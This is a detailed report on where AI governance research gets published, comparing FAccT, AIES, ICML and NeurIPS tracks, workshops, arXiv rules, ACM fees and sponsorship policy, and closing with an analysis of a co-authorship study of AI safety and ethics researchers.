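FAccT took 92 days to reach its final decisions for 2026, and authors waited more than five months between submitting a paper and presenting it. At EurIPS, presentations took place 51 days after the submission deadline. The shorter wait can allow research on a new law or a newly released model to reach officials before they make a decision.

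The workshops are also more open to unfinished work. EurIPS accepted "tiny papers" of two pages, and Regulatable ML took short papers of up to four. Someone with one promising experiment, or a lawyer who needs an engineer's opinion on an idea for an insurance rule, can get comments before spending a year on it. EurIPS also welcomed papers that had already passed peer review or appeared elsewhere, so its poster session could include both rough ideas and finished articles.

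The main weakness of these workshops is shallow review. A reviewer with two weeks and several papers can judge whether an idea is interesting and plausible, but will rarely repeat a calculation or check a long legal argument. Neither the EurIPS nor the Regulatable ML call for papers lists a date for authors to respond to reviews. EurIPS reviewers read only the main text of a tiny paper, so the evidence in its appendix may go unchecked.

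ICML's main conference has a much larger review system. Dudík reports that for 2026, 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs handled 24,661 submissions, with 251 senior area chairs above them. A large system also makes many mistakes, but it provides more chances to catch an error in a paper. A workshop's eight organisers have to do most of this checking themselves, while also booking speakers and arranging the posters.

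Errors in workshop papers matter more in governance than in most of machine learning. If a workshop paper on image recognition is wrong, other researchers will probably find out when they try the method. A mistaken claim that inspectors can detect secret training could end up in a treaty proposal, where few readers could test it. An official reading a workshop paper can take its acceptance only as a sign that a few specialists found it worth discussing.

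Workshop papers also bring less formal credit, and they can be harder to find later. Neither Regulatable ML nor EurIPS published proceedings. EurIPS promised links to the accepted papers on the workshop's website, which is less reliable than a publisher's archive because someone has to keep the site running after the organisers move on.

It is hard to tell how much the contact with officials achieves. The organisers of an earlier ICML workshop on generative AI and law wrote in ICML's 2024 programme that people had repeatedly told them the first edition changed the direction of PhD students' research and started new lines of inquiry in law and policy. They were making the case for their next edition, so they had a reason to report praise. It is still plausible that a conversation with a regulator can change what a student works on, since students can change topic quickly.

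Influence on the rules themselves would take longer to appear but would be easier to trace. Sioli's list suggests looking in codes of practice and the terms of safety tenders. If one of these adopted a test first shown on a poster in Vancouver, that would be much better evidence of influence than the officials' attendance.

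## What acceptance lets an author do next

Authors can normally publish a paper elsewhere after presenting it at an AI governance workshop, but usually not after it appears in full in the FAccT or AIES proceedings, because most conferences and journals want work that hasn't been formally published. Computer scientists call the workshop paper non-archival and the proceedings paper archival.

Whether a venue is archival matters most to interdisciplinary teams. A computer scientist usually wants archival publication, because hiring committees count the proceedings paper. A law professor may need an article in a law review, whose editors may refuse research that has already appeared in proceedings. Before picking a first venue, such a team has to decide where the final version should appear.

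### FAccT's two options

FAccT sets the same page limit and quality standard for archival and non-archival papers, and doesn't tell reviewers which kind they are reading. Non-archival papers can keep their own field's citation style, such as the Bluebook that American lawyers use. If the chairs accept a non-archival paper, its authors present it like everyone else. Under FAccT's 2026 instructions, the proceedings then include only the title, authors' names and abstract, although the conference website can link to the full text.

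The choice becomes final at the abstract deadline, which for the 2027 meeting was 27 October 2026, about five months before the final decisions.

FAccT's non-archival option is only for people who plan to publish in a journal. They may submit a paper that a journal is already reviewing, as long as no journal has accepted it by FAccT's submission deadline. They may not present a paper under this option and then publish it at another archival conference.

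FAccT lets authors publish only an abstract, but few do. Of the 218 papers accepted for 2025, it published 206 in full and 11 (about 5%) as abstracts, and one was withdrawn.

The main reason is probably that most FAccT authors work in fields where proceedings count. But some lawyers must be choosing the archival option too. Law and policy was the primary focus area of about 9% of accepted papers in 2026. A similar share in 2025 would have been about 20 papers. Even if all 11 abstracts came from this group, at least eight of its papers would have appeared in full.

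A lawyer could have good reasons to choose the non-archival option, but a non-archival paper adds little to a CV until a journal accepts it, which may take a year or never happen. A computer scientist on the team, perhaps a student who needs publications, will probably prefer the proceedings. American law review articles often run to 20,000 words or more, far longer than a 14-page FAccT paper, so a lawyer might publish the short version at FAccT and hope that a law review will treat a much longer one as new work.

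It is also possible that lawyers who want to publish in a law review don't submit to FAccT, in which case the non-archival option isn't attracting the people it is meant for. The 2025 figures cover only accepted papers, so they can't show how many authors asked for non-archival treatment and were turned down.

AIES may give authors more time to choose between archival and non-archival publication. Its 2026 call requires the non-archival option for papers under review at a journal, but gives no deadline for other authors to choose. Authors who publish only the abstract must link to the full text and keep the link working for at least two years.

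### Submitting the same paper twice

FAccT bans papers that are substantially similar to work under review at another conference or journal, except that non-archival papers may also be under review at a journal. Authors waiting to hear from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, may still register an abstract at FAccT. They must withdraw before the full-paper deadline, about a week later, if CHI has accepted the paper or will still be reviewing it after that date.

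The AIES ban on published papers also covers those that a journal or an archival conference has accepted but not yet published. The call doesn't mention papers under review at another conference, but the other conference will usually forbid submitting them to AIES at the same time.

Workshops restrict later publication less than conferences do. Regulatable ML, for example, was non-archival, so authors could collect comments there and still submit to a conference. AIES welcomes extended versions of workshop papers, but asks for substantial new content if the workshop formally published the original.

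Neither conference treats a preprint as prior publication, so authors can put a paper online before they submit it if a preprint server accepts it.

### What ACM charges

Archival publication at FAccT can cost money. On 1 January 2026 ACM made all its new publications free to read and moved the cost to authors and their institutions. Universities can join ACM Open, a scheme that covers their researchers' papers. Authors outside the scheme pay for each paper unless they get one of the rare waivers.

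For 2026 conferences, ACM's open access charge was $250 for members of ACM or one of its special interest groups and $350 for everyone else, according to *ACMs New Open Access Publishing Model*, a notice from the design conference ACM DIS. Those prices included a temporary 65% discount funded by ACM, so the full prices would be roughly $700 and $1,000. FAccT's August 2026 author guide listed no prices for 2027.

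FAccT reports that about 76% of papers at ACM-sponsored conferences carry no charge for authors and that more than 2,600 institutions have joined the scheme.

Whether there is a fee to publish depends on the institution of the corresponding author, the person who deals with the publisher. Suppose a professor at a participating university writes a paper with a researcher at a small nonprofit that hasn't joined. The university's membership covers the paper if the professor is the corresponding author, but the team may get a bill if the nonprofit researcher is. FAccT advises authors to check this when they complete ACM's rights form, while they can still change the corresponding author.

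The charge for publishing an article therefore falls mainly on teams with nobody at a participating institution, such as independent researchers and small advocacy groups. Authors who publish only an abstract presumably don't have to pay it.

ACM's charge shouldn't apply to AIES papers, since AAAI publishes them. However, AAAI Press required authors to sign a copyright assignment for 2024 papers, which could make it harder to reprint the same text in a journal.

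### Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

Authors whose paper mainly argues for a view, instead of reporting a new result, have another archival outlet in position paper tracks. ICML had one by 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. Both conferences review these papers and include them in their proceedings.

ICML's reviewers judge whether a paper makes a compelling case that more machine learning researchers should hear, even if they disagree with it. ICML's suggested topics include regulation, such as licensing and monitoring after release. The paper must answer at least one credible opposing view in its main text. Reviewers also look for a call to action that specifies who should do what, so people who write policy briefs should find the format familiar.

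The 2025 papers show that governance arguments can do well at ICML. The list of talks in the computer science bibliography dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) includes Ruth Appel's paper on what AI regulation can learn from social media regulation, and one by Sanchaita Hazra and colleagues on why AI safety should prioritise the future of work. Either subject would have suited FAccT or AIES.

The NeurIPS pilot was much harder to get into in its first year. After submissions closed, NeurIPS (2025) counted 657 papers and desk-rejected 140. In a later review, NeurIPS (2025) put the total at nearly 700, of which 496 received full consideration and 40 were accepted. That is 8% of the papers considered, or about 6% of the 657. For comparison, the main track at ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 papers, or 27% of its submissions.

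The NeurIPS chairs kept the number of acceptances low to give each accepted author more attention. A rejection was therefore weak evidence that a paper was bad, and the chairs told authors that some high-scoring papers had been rejected.

The pilot also ran late. About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, according to NeurIPS (2026), and some authors missed deadlines elsewhere while they waited. Since archival venues rarely allow simultaneous review, a late rejection can delay a paper by months.

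For 2026, the chairs planned to bring acceptance standards closer to those of the other NeurIPS tracks and to let authors discuss reviews with the reviewers. Submissions rose to 969. The chairs also required people to write papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

NeurIPS (2026) checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18%, and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. Authors could submit a version history showing that they had developed the substance before a model edited the text. Anyone who uses a model to polish a policy argument therefore has reason to keep the earlier drafts.

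To test the detector, the chairs took passages from ten FAccT papers of 2022, before ChatGPT, and had a model edit or rewrite them. The detector flagged none of the passages the model had only copy-edited. That is reassuring, but ten passages are too few to show how often it would wrongly flag one of the 969 submissions.

The chairs also compared their track with FAccT. In 2025, 28.5% of NeurIPS position papers had at least half their text in passages the detector flagged, compared with 1% of FAccT papers. Part of this gap may exist because the FAccT papers had all passed review, while the NeurIPS ones were submissions. The NeurIPS figure rose to 70.5% in 2026.

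### arXiv's rule on position papers

Many AI researchers put their preprints on arXiv, a free public server, and a governance author could once post an argument there first and look for a conference later. On 31 October 2025, arXiv's staff announced in *Attention Authors* that the computer science section now takes position papers and review articles only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review.

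arXiv's staff blamed a flood of papers that language models had made quick and easy to write. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. The staff presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy, because arXiv had never routinely accepted such papers, although its moderators had let some in. These papers now need proof of peer review, and arXiv will probably reject any that lack it.

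Acceptance at a workshop doesn't satisfy the rule, according to an arXiv statement that appears in a Hacker News discussion (dw64, 2025). FAccT, AIES and the two position-paper tracks should qualify because they are conference venues with full peer review.

A workshop's acceptance alone would not get a position paper onto arXiv. Peter Barnett's argument at the 2026 ICML workshop, that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI if they wait, looks a lot like a position paper. The rule doesn't affect Naci Cankaya's experiments from the same workshop on checking a rival's computers, because they are ordinary research.

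Many governance papers fall between these two kinds. A team might test a chatbot and then spend half the paper arguing for a new liability rule, and arXiv's moderators would have to decide which kind of paper it was. arXiv's rule covers only the computer science section, but authors can't rely on submitting to another section to avoid it, because moderators can move papers between sections.

The biggest change for policy papers is the delay before they can go on arXiv. A position paper submitted to NeurIPS on 6 May 2026 could not be posted there until the decisions, scheduled for 24 September. That wait of four and a half months is a problem if a legislature is debating the subject in June.

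Authors whose papers arXiv now declines can still publish them elsewhere. AIES allows preprints on SSRN, a server popular with lawyers and social scientists. The Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford authors a permanent identifier for such papers. A think tank can use its own website, and anyone can email a PDF to an official. Being kept off arXiv probably hurts unknown authors without an institution behind them the most, because AI researchers are less likely to come across their work in those other places.

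The rule also makes the position-paper tracks more valuable, since acceptance now also qualifies a paper for arXiv. This may have contributed to the 47% rise in submissions at NeurIPS between 2025 and 2026. But submissions have also been rising at other computer science conferences, and AI tools make position papers easier to write, so the rule's effect could be small.

### One paper's route through 2026

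Suppose the law professor and the computer scientist with the housing chatbot audit finish their paper in the first week of January 2026. These are the main dates:

| Venue | Paper due | Final decision | Meeting | What the proceedings print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2026 | 13 January | Planned for 8 April, sent a week late | 25–28 June | Full paper or abstract |
| ICML position track | 28 January | Before the July meeting | July | Full paper |
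| ICML governance workshop | 24 April, as ICML suggested | 15 May | 10 July | Normally nothing |
| NeurIPS position track | 6 May | 24 September | December | Full paper |
| AIES 2026 | 21 May | 16 July | 12–14 October | Full paper or abstract |
| FAccT 2027 | 3 November | 23 March 2027 | 21–24 June 2027 | Full paper or abstract |

The computer scientist wants a proceedings paper, and the professor wants a law review article. They have to choose by 8 January, FAccT's abstract deadline, after which they can't change their choice.

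Authors who choose archival publication can't send the paper to another conference or journal while FAccT is considering it. A first-round rejection, on 2 March, leaves them more than seven weeks before the workshop deadline and 11 weeks before the AIES one. They have less time if FAccT asks for a revision and then rejects the paper. FAccT planned to announce its final decisions around 8 April but did so a week late, nine days before the workshop deadline and five weeks before the AIES one.

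They could submit to both the workshop and AIES. The workshop's decision is due six days before the AIES deadline, so they might be able to use its reviewers' comments in the AIES version. If the workshop rejects them, they can still submit to AIES. Acceptance by the workshop would let them show the audit to officials in Seoul on 10 July, six days before AIES announces its decisions.

If AIES accepts the full paper, it comes out in October and the author can stop looking for a venue. If AIES rejects it, the author has almost 16 weeks to prepare for FAccT 2027. Another mid-January deadline would have left about six months to improve the paper, but also a longer wait for the next review.

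FAccT's move to November also gives authors time to submit to ICML after a first-round rejection. FAccT 2027's first decisions are due on 22 December 2026. Huang, Mairal and colleagues give ICML's next submission deadline as 22 January 2027 in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. If the position track's deadline is close to that date, as it was to the main deadline in 2026, authors with a policy argument will have about a month to rework it. In 2026, the position track's deadline passed while FAccT was still reviewing.

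The new calendar also has drawbacks. Authors will wait 230 days from submission to the opening of FAccT 2027, compared with 163 days for FAccT 2026. A team that finishes an audit in December 2026 will have missed the deadline for FAccT 2027, whereas a year earlier it would have had several weeks left to submit.

Suppose the professor wins the argument and the team registers the paper as non-archival. They can then send it to law reviews while FAccT is reviewing it. American law reviews generally choose most of their articles in two seasons, starting around February and August, and let authors submit to many reviews at once. The team would probably need to write a longer version for the law reviews.

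If a law review accepts the article in March, the team can apparently still present it at FAccT, which excludes only papers that a journal had accepted by FAccT's submission deadline. But the team could no longer submit it to AIES in May, because AIES excludes papers that a journal has already accepted.

If FAccT and all the law reviews reject the paper that spring, the team can submit it to AIES in May as a non-archival paper. They would hear back on 16 July, in time to use AIES's reviews before the law reviews' August season. They could instead give up on law reviews and submit to AIES as an archival paper, since FAccT's ban on taking a paper to another archival conference applies to what authors plan when they submit to FAccT. But if AIES published the full paper in October, a law review could refuse the same text the following February.

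## Who writes, who reviews and who pays

FAccT's members have published several studies of their own conference, so its participants are better documented than those of AIES or the ICML workshop.

### Disciplines and topics

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read the 224 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021 and labelled them by topic, method and discipline. They classed 61.3% as STEM, 29.7% as humanities, social sciences or arts, and 9.9% (about 22 papers) as law. The shares overlap because a paper could have more than one label.

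FAccT 2026 had 30 papers with law and policy as their primary focus area, almost the same share of a much larger programme. But Laufer and colleagues judged each paper's discipline themselves, while the 2026 authors labelled their own papers. Both measures also describe papers rather than people. A computer scientist can write about discrimination law, and a lawyer can be one of six authors on a statistical paper.

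Fairness was a topic in 69% of the early papers and accountability in 26%. Most of the work on accountability concerned self-governance, such as auditing tools or industry standards that a company could adopt. Little of it covered regulation or how to enforce compliance. This limits how useful the research is to governments, since a company can ignore even an excellent auditing tool unless a law requires it to use one.

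Laufer and colleagues also found that law, social science and ethics became more common topics over the four years, using software that identifies groups of words that tend to appear together. FAccT has since published studies of New York's audit law and the EU's AI Act, the kind of paper they found missing. Labelling the papers published since 2021 in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

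### Reviewers from different fields

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. On a scale from one to five, respondents gave FAccT 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, and 3.11 for how reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of reviews.

Only 60 people, or 6.5%, answered. Even if they had been a random sample, the second score could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.6 among all members, so it doesn't show whether members on average think the mix helps or hurts. But they were volunteers, and three quarters had STEM expertise. None of the 54 who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian.

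The written comments are more informative than the scores. Some respondents wanted separate tracks and reviewers for each area, but one objected that this would create silos. Another complained about people who read a handful of papers in another field and then think they can contribute to it. A specialist reviewer would catch that kind of mistake, which is a good argument for matching papers to reviewers by discipline. But a specialist may also reject a useful paper for ignoring the field's conventions.

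FAccT uses focus areas to steer papers towards suitable reviewers without dividing the conference. Its 2025 chairs came from computer science, philosophy and law, and AIES similarly aims to have chairs from four fields. Still, FAccT's chairs in both 2025 and 2026 described consistent reviewing across disciplines as a continuing challenge.

### Templates, page limits and credit

Authors from law and policy also have to learn the customs of computer science, starting with the paper template. FAccT offers one for Word and one for LaTeX, a typesetting system that computer scientists commonly use but most lawyers have never needed. According to FAccT's 2025 chairs, many authors who used the Word template had trouble preparing their papers. The layout also caused confusion, because papers had one column when submitted for review but two when finished.

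The 2025 chairs desk-rejected 48 papers for breaking rules on formatting, anonymity or other requirements. They did not say how many came from Word users or from outside computer science, so it is unclear whether the rules affected lawyers more than others. The chairs advised their successors to give Word users detailed instructions and to reconsider the two layouts. They published the review guides and also emailed reviewers and area chairs at each stage to explain what came next.

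The page limit probably causes more trouble for lawyers than for computer scientists, who can often move a proof or extra results to the appendix and leave the main argument intact. In a legal article, the detailed reading of statutes and cases usually is the argument, so moving it to an appendix that reviewers may skip is risky.

Credit can also be hard to judge across fields. Law professors and philosophers often publish alone, whereas computer science papers tend to have several authors. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. A law school's hiring committee that doesn't know this could assume that the last author is the least important.

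An author-contribution statement can help by setting out who did what. In the housing chatbot example, it could record that the professor analysed the city's benefit rules and the computer scientist designed the 500 questions. FAccT (2026) asks authors to leave the statement out at submission if it could identify them, so reviewers may never see it. It helps with employers after publication, but it cannot make a committee value a share of a joint paper as highly as a single-author article.

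### CRAFT sessions

Papers suit people whose employers reward publishing, but a tenants' organiser or a journalist has little reason to spend months on a 14-page article and then wait for reviews. FAccT's CRAFT track lets them take part through a workshop, panel, exhibition or game. On its 2026 programme page, FAccT describes the track as a bridge to people in journalism, organising, art, education, advocacy and governance.

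Several 2026 sessions dealt directly with policy. One was about Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal agencies must complete before they deploy an automated decision system. Agencies publish their answers but not the reasoning behind them. The organisers planned to ask participants to look for unstated assumptions, such as what an agency counts as harm. The organisers then planned to publish extra questions for lawyers, advocates and affected communities to ask.

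Another session was a two-hour workshop for 30 researchers, policy experts and community organisers on how AI affects trans people and where existing policies fall short. A third compared campaigns against welfare algorithms in Colombia, France, India and Poland. Its organisers wanted to write a short guide to what researchers should do and avoid when supporting such campaigns.

FAccT's 2025 programme included lawyers from the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, who had worked with data scientists to trace how venture-backed firms were gaining a larger share of the US defence budget. Other organisers planned a panel on AI in the workplace with speakers from unions such as the Writers Guild of America and National Nurses United. A nurse who has bargained over monitoring software may know things about it that would take an outside auditor months to learn.

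The CRAFT listings include far more campaigners, artists and academics than serving officials. An author who wanted to talk to a regulator would probably have done better at the ICML workshop in Vancouver, where government staff held office hours. CRAFT is more useful for asking affected people whether a research question makes sense.

### What FAccT's members want

One CRAFT session in 2025 led to a poll on the future of the conference. Dudy and colleagues asked six participants to complete phrases such as "FAccT should" and "FAccT is not", which produced 33 statements. They put these on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own but can't reply to each other directly. When voting closed on 1 August, 128 people had cast 4,531 votes. Dudy and colleagues kept 59 statements for the analysis.

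The participants agreed on a good deal. Some 89% thought FAccT should be open and welcoming, 67% said it was doing well at respectful exchange between disciplines, and 59% considered its content and attendees US-centric. That last figure is an impression, not a count of authors' countries. Opinions on money were much more divided:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices should depend on the income level of the attendee's country | 68% | 14% | 19% |
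| FAccT is mostly focused on computer science | 25% | 47% | 28% |
| Big corporations should not sponsor FAccT | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| FAccT should take industry money, but only the minimum it needs to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| FAccT should cut sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |

Two of the pass figures come from subtraction. Almost no voters wanted to give up support for attendees, but a third wanted to refuse a kind of sponsor that helps pay for it. Someone can hold both views if they think foundations or governments would replace that sponsor's money.

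Dudy and colleagues also report 72% support for scrutinising the prominence of corporate papers. That figure may overstate support, because the same statement called for FAccT to include more people and topics from outside the US and Europe, and some voters may have agreed mainly with that part. At most 50 people voted on it.

The poll results differed from the reaction at the conference's town hall that June, where a member raised concerns about corporate funding and received a standing ovation. Observers could easily have mistaken the ovation for general agreement. Supporters of sponsorship may have kept quiet in public, or different people may have voted online.

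The poll's sample was small and voluntary. The 128 participants equal about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's general Slack channel, and someone could in theory have voted more than once from different devices. Only nine people came back later to vote on newer statements, so those received fewer votes. The poll was anonymous and collected no demographic information, so nobody can check whether lawyers voted differently from computer scientists, or how many of those who voted to keep corporate sponsors worked for one.

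### The critics' case against company money

Company sponsorship had been contentious for years. In March 2021, FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor in protest after the company fired two of its leading AI ethics researchers, according to *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, a post from CITP, a research centre at Princeton.

The most detailed criticism came the following year, when Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that technology companies use FAccT to show that they take ethics seriously. They also argued that company involvement steers the conference towards technical fixes and away from people who have suffered harm. Their examples include a popular fair in 2020 where activist groups set up tables. Google's AI ethics team had rented the venue, which Young,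 Katell and Krafft think made Google look more radical than it was.

Critics of industry funding cite evidence from medicine that money can influence research. Tobacco companies spent decades funding studies of other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity, and then cited the results as proof that the cause was uncertain. Reviews of drug trials have found that company-funded trials are more likely to favour the company's product, even when the methods are sound. Funders can get this result without falsifying anything, because unfavourable trials may never be published.

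Their main example from FAccT is a 2021 paper on Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University audited the software for Pymetrics, which paid them and limited what they would examine. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, who was the last author. The lead researcher, Christo Wilson, sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper.

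The audit tested the software against the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, if half the applicants in the most successful group pass a screening, at least 40% of every other group should pass. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited". Young and colleagues object that the four-fifths rule is a very narrow definition of fairness. They also doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed.

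Wilson's team disclosed the funding and the limits in the published paper, and said that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues do not show that the findings were wrong, and accept that an independent team might have reached the same ones. Their stronger point is that a company could use FAccT's acceptance in its marketing even though the reviewers may not have known who paid for the work.

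But Pymetrics is not on the list of 2021 sponsors that Young and colleagues give, so a ban on corporate sponsors would not have affected this paper. The case supports stricter rules on company-funded research, but it provides little evidence about whether a donation to the conference changes which papers are accepted. On that question, the critics rely mostly on the comparison with medicine.

### What the money pays for

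FAccT's Executive Committee commissioned the *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), which published the accounts for the 2022 conference. Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and the review acknowledges this conflict of interest.

| Source of income, 2022 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | $260,000 | 34% |
| A one-off grant from ACM | $223,000 | 29% |
| Registration fees | $187,000 | 24% |
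| Foundations | $105,000 | 14% |

DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon gave $75,000 each, as did Luminate, a foundation. FAccT spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, and another $80,000 on a programme for scholars from underrepresented groups and a community keynote. Together these cost slightly more than the companies donated in total. The money goes into one pool, so nobody can trace a particular expense to one donor, but without the companies FAccT would have had to find the same amount elsewhere or drop most of this support.

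Barocas and Hildebrandt estimate that registration fees fell nearly $200,000 short of the conference's essential costs. They put those costs at $386,500, but the items they name as essential add up to $336,500, so the shortfall was closer to $150,000. The $50,000 difference equals the budget for invited speakers, which they count as optional elsewhere. Their conclusion still holds, because the fees fell far short of even the lower total.

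Replacing the company money with fees would have been hard. Fee income would have had to rise to about 2.4 times its actual level, and higher fees might have kept some people away. FAccT could charge company employees more and students less, but Barocas and Hildebrandt doubt that this would raise enough. Lower fees also don't help people who can't afford the flight.

They also question whether foundations are a cleaner source of funding. Many foundations owe their wealth to industry and invest it in companies that critics want FAccT to avoid. Foundations also fund advocacy groups, so an academic conference that asks them for more money could be taking it from people who work directly with those harmed.

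Their other argument is that sponsorship works like a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. The comparison is weak because sponsors, unlike taxpayers, get publicity for their money and can stop paying if they dislike the research. According to FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, a $75,000 sponsor gets signage, thanks from the stage, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. Those contact details could be valuable to a company that wants to hire AI ethics researchers, and Barocas and Hildebrandt themselves count influence over careers among the risks of sponsorship.

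### The 2023 rules

FAccT already barred sponsors from influencing the choice of papers, speakers or committee members, and from deciding how the conference spent their money. For the 2022 meeting, its Steering Committee, a large advisory body, voted on individual sponsors. It rejected Google and Meta but allowed a donation from DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google.

Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes punish whichever company has been in the news, but they decided against detailed criteria because these would be hard to write and invite long arguments about wording. They also thought formal criteria would let an accepted sponsor claim FAccT's approval. Instead, they made 22 recommendations, mostly about disclosure and limits on any one organisation's influence.

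The Steering Committee adopted a number of these in October 2023. Under the by-laws published by FAccT (2023):

- The sponsorship chairs should aim to keep each sponsor's share of sponsorship money to 20% or less.
- FAccT should post online what each sponsor gave and received, along with the conference's expenses.
- Members of the Steering and Executive Committees must disclose their employers, funding and financial interests, going back at least five years.
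- The Executive Committee can't appoint a second person from the same institution, or a second employee of any company.

Barocas and Hildebrandt found sponsorship policies at four computing conferences besides FAccT, including NeurIPS, but none at AIES or ICML. One of the four, a computational linguistics conference, had adapted its policy directly from FAccT's.

The 20% target wouldn't have changed much in 2022, when the four largest sponsors each gave 20.5%. It also applies to each sponsor separately, so five companies could provide all the sponsorship money. Barocas and Hildebrandt had recommended targets for industry's total share, ideally below the share from other sources, but the by-laws set no such target.

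They had also proposed that no more than two Steering Committee members should come from one organisation. At the time, seven of the 72 members were from Microsoft, and 18 had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Another proposal would have kept people from voting on their own employer or its competitors. The by-laws' record of the October changes includes neither proposal.

The limit on company employees doesn't cover professors with company grants. FAccT's page of Executive Committee disclosures (FAccT, 2022, updated since) lists six members. None works for a technology company, but three report research money from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI. Another member, Meg Young, was the lead author of the 2022 critique, so at least one prominent critic now helps to run the conference.

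FAccT does not seem to publish its accounts in the way its by-laws require. In its sponsorship policy, it promises to present projected budgets at the town hall and post final figures on its Slack, where a journalist or member of the public is unlikely to see them. Its governance page still describes the 2023 recommendations as awaiting approval.

In 2022, every new sponsor went to a vote. Now the sponsorship chairs notify the Steering Committee, whose members have at least a week to object, and there is a vote only if at least two do.

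None of this would prevent another case like Pymetrics, because the Executive Committee limited the review to conference sponsorship and left out sponsored research. FAccT separately requires authors to disclose grants, jobs, fees and board seats from the previous 36 months, but the 2026 author guide tells them to leave the competing interests section out of the submission if it could identify them. Reviewers could therefore recommend a company-funded audit without knowing who paid for it. One solution would be for authors to send their disclosures separately to the program chairs, who could check them before making the final decision.

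## How separate fairness and frontier-risk researchers are

Published counts of who works with whom compare AI ethics with AI safety as whole fields. Governance research is a small part of each, so the counts give only indirect evidence about fairness-focused and frontier-risk governance researchers.

The most detailed count uses co-authorship records. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. The fields seem separate, but probably less so than that figure suggests.

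### How papers and authors got their labels

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues, published from 2020 to 2025. The venues included general machine learning conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS, several for language processing, and three specialised ones: FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Two filters then removed most of the papers:

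- A keyword search looked for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". It kept 11,831 papers.
- A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each remaining title and abstract and rejected papers that were mainly about something else. It kept 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors.

FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the final papers, or 21%.

The second filter was necessary because the keywords let in so much irrelevant work. In a test on 225 papers, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model did much better. In a sample of 120, its decisions matched one human annotator's 109 times and the other's 113 times.

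However, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords to label the papers that were left. Each paper's score is

$$s = \frac{\text{safety keywords}}{\text{safety keywords} + \text{ethics keywords}}$$

A paper that scores 1 counts as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers together.

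| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The author network contains only the 4,564 people with two or more papers, and just over half of them are mixed. Some of the mixed researchers do work in both fields. But the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", and one such word in one abstract is enough to make a fairness researcher mixed. This is more likely to happen to people with more papers, so leaving out those with only one raises the mixed share.

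### Homophily and shortest paths in a small network

Suppose A, B and C work on safety, and D, E and F work on ethics. A line between two people means they have written a paper together. Lines connect everyone within each group, but the only line between the groups connects C and D.

Homophily is the share of links that join people from the same group. Six of this network's seven links do, so its homophily is 6/7, or 86%. For the safety group alone, three of the four links involving its members are internal, or 75%. The overall figure is higher than either group's because the link between C and D is counted once for each group but only once in the total.

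The shortest path between two people is the one with the fewest links, or hops. Person A reaches person F in three hops, through C and D. Of the nine pairs with one person from each group, five are at most two hops apart and four are three hops apart.

Every path between the groups includes C or D. But if the six labels were assigned at random, an average of 87% of the shortest paths between groups would still include one of them, because they are in the middle of the network. A finding that two fields are connected only through a few people therefore means little without a comparison to random labels.

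### The results beside chance

Roytburg and Miller made two such comparisons. In one, they kept the network and shuffled the labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but rewired the links to random partners.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one group | 83.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shortest paths between groups that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
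| The same for the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Cross-group pairs within five hops of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not reported |

For homophily, they report only that a result this high is very unlikely to arise by chance. The other comparisons show a smaller effect than the headline figure suggests. The top 1%, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of the paths between the fields, but they would be on 52.9% if the labels were random.

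### What happened to the mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That is hard to reconcile with a network in which 51% of the authors are mixed.

Their other figures show how they must have counted. They give homophily as 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If there were only two groups, then for every link between the groups there would be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The overall figure would be

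$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} = 83.1\%$$

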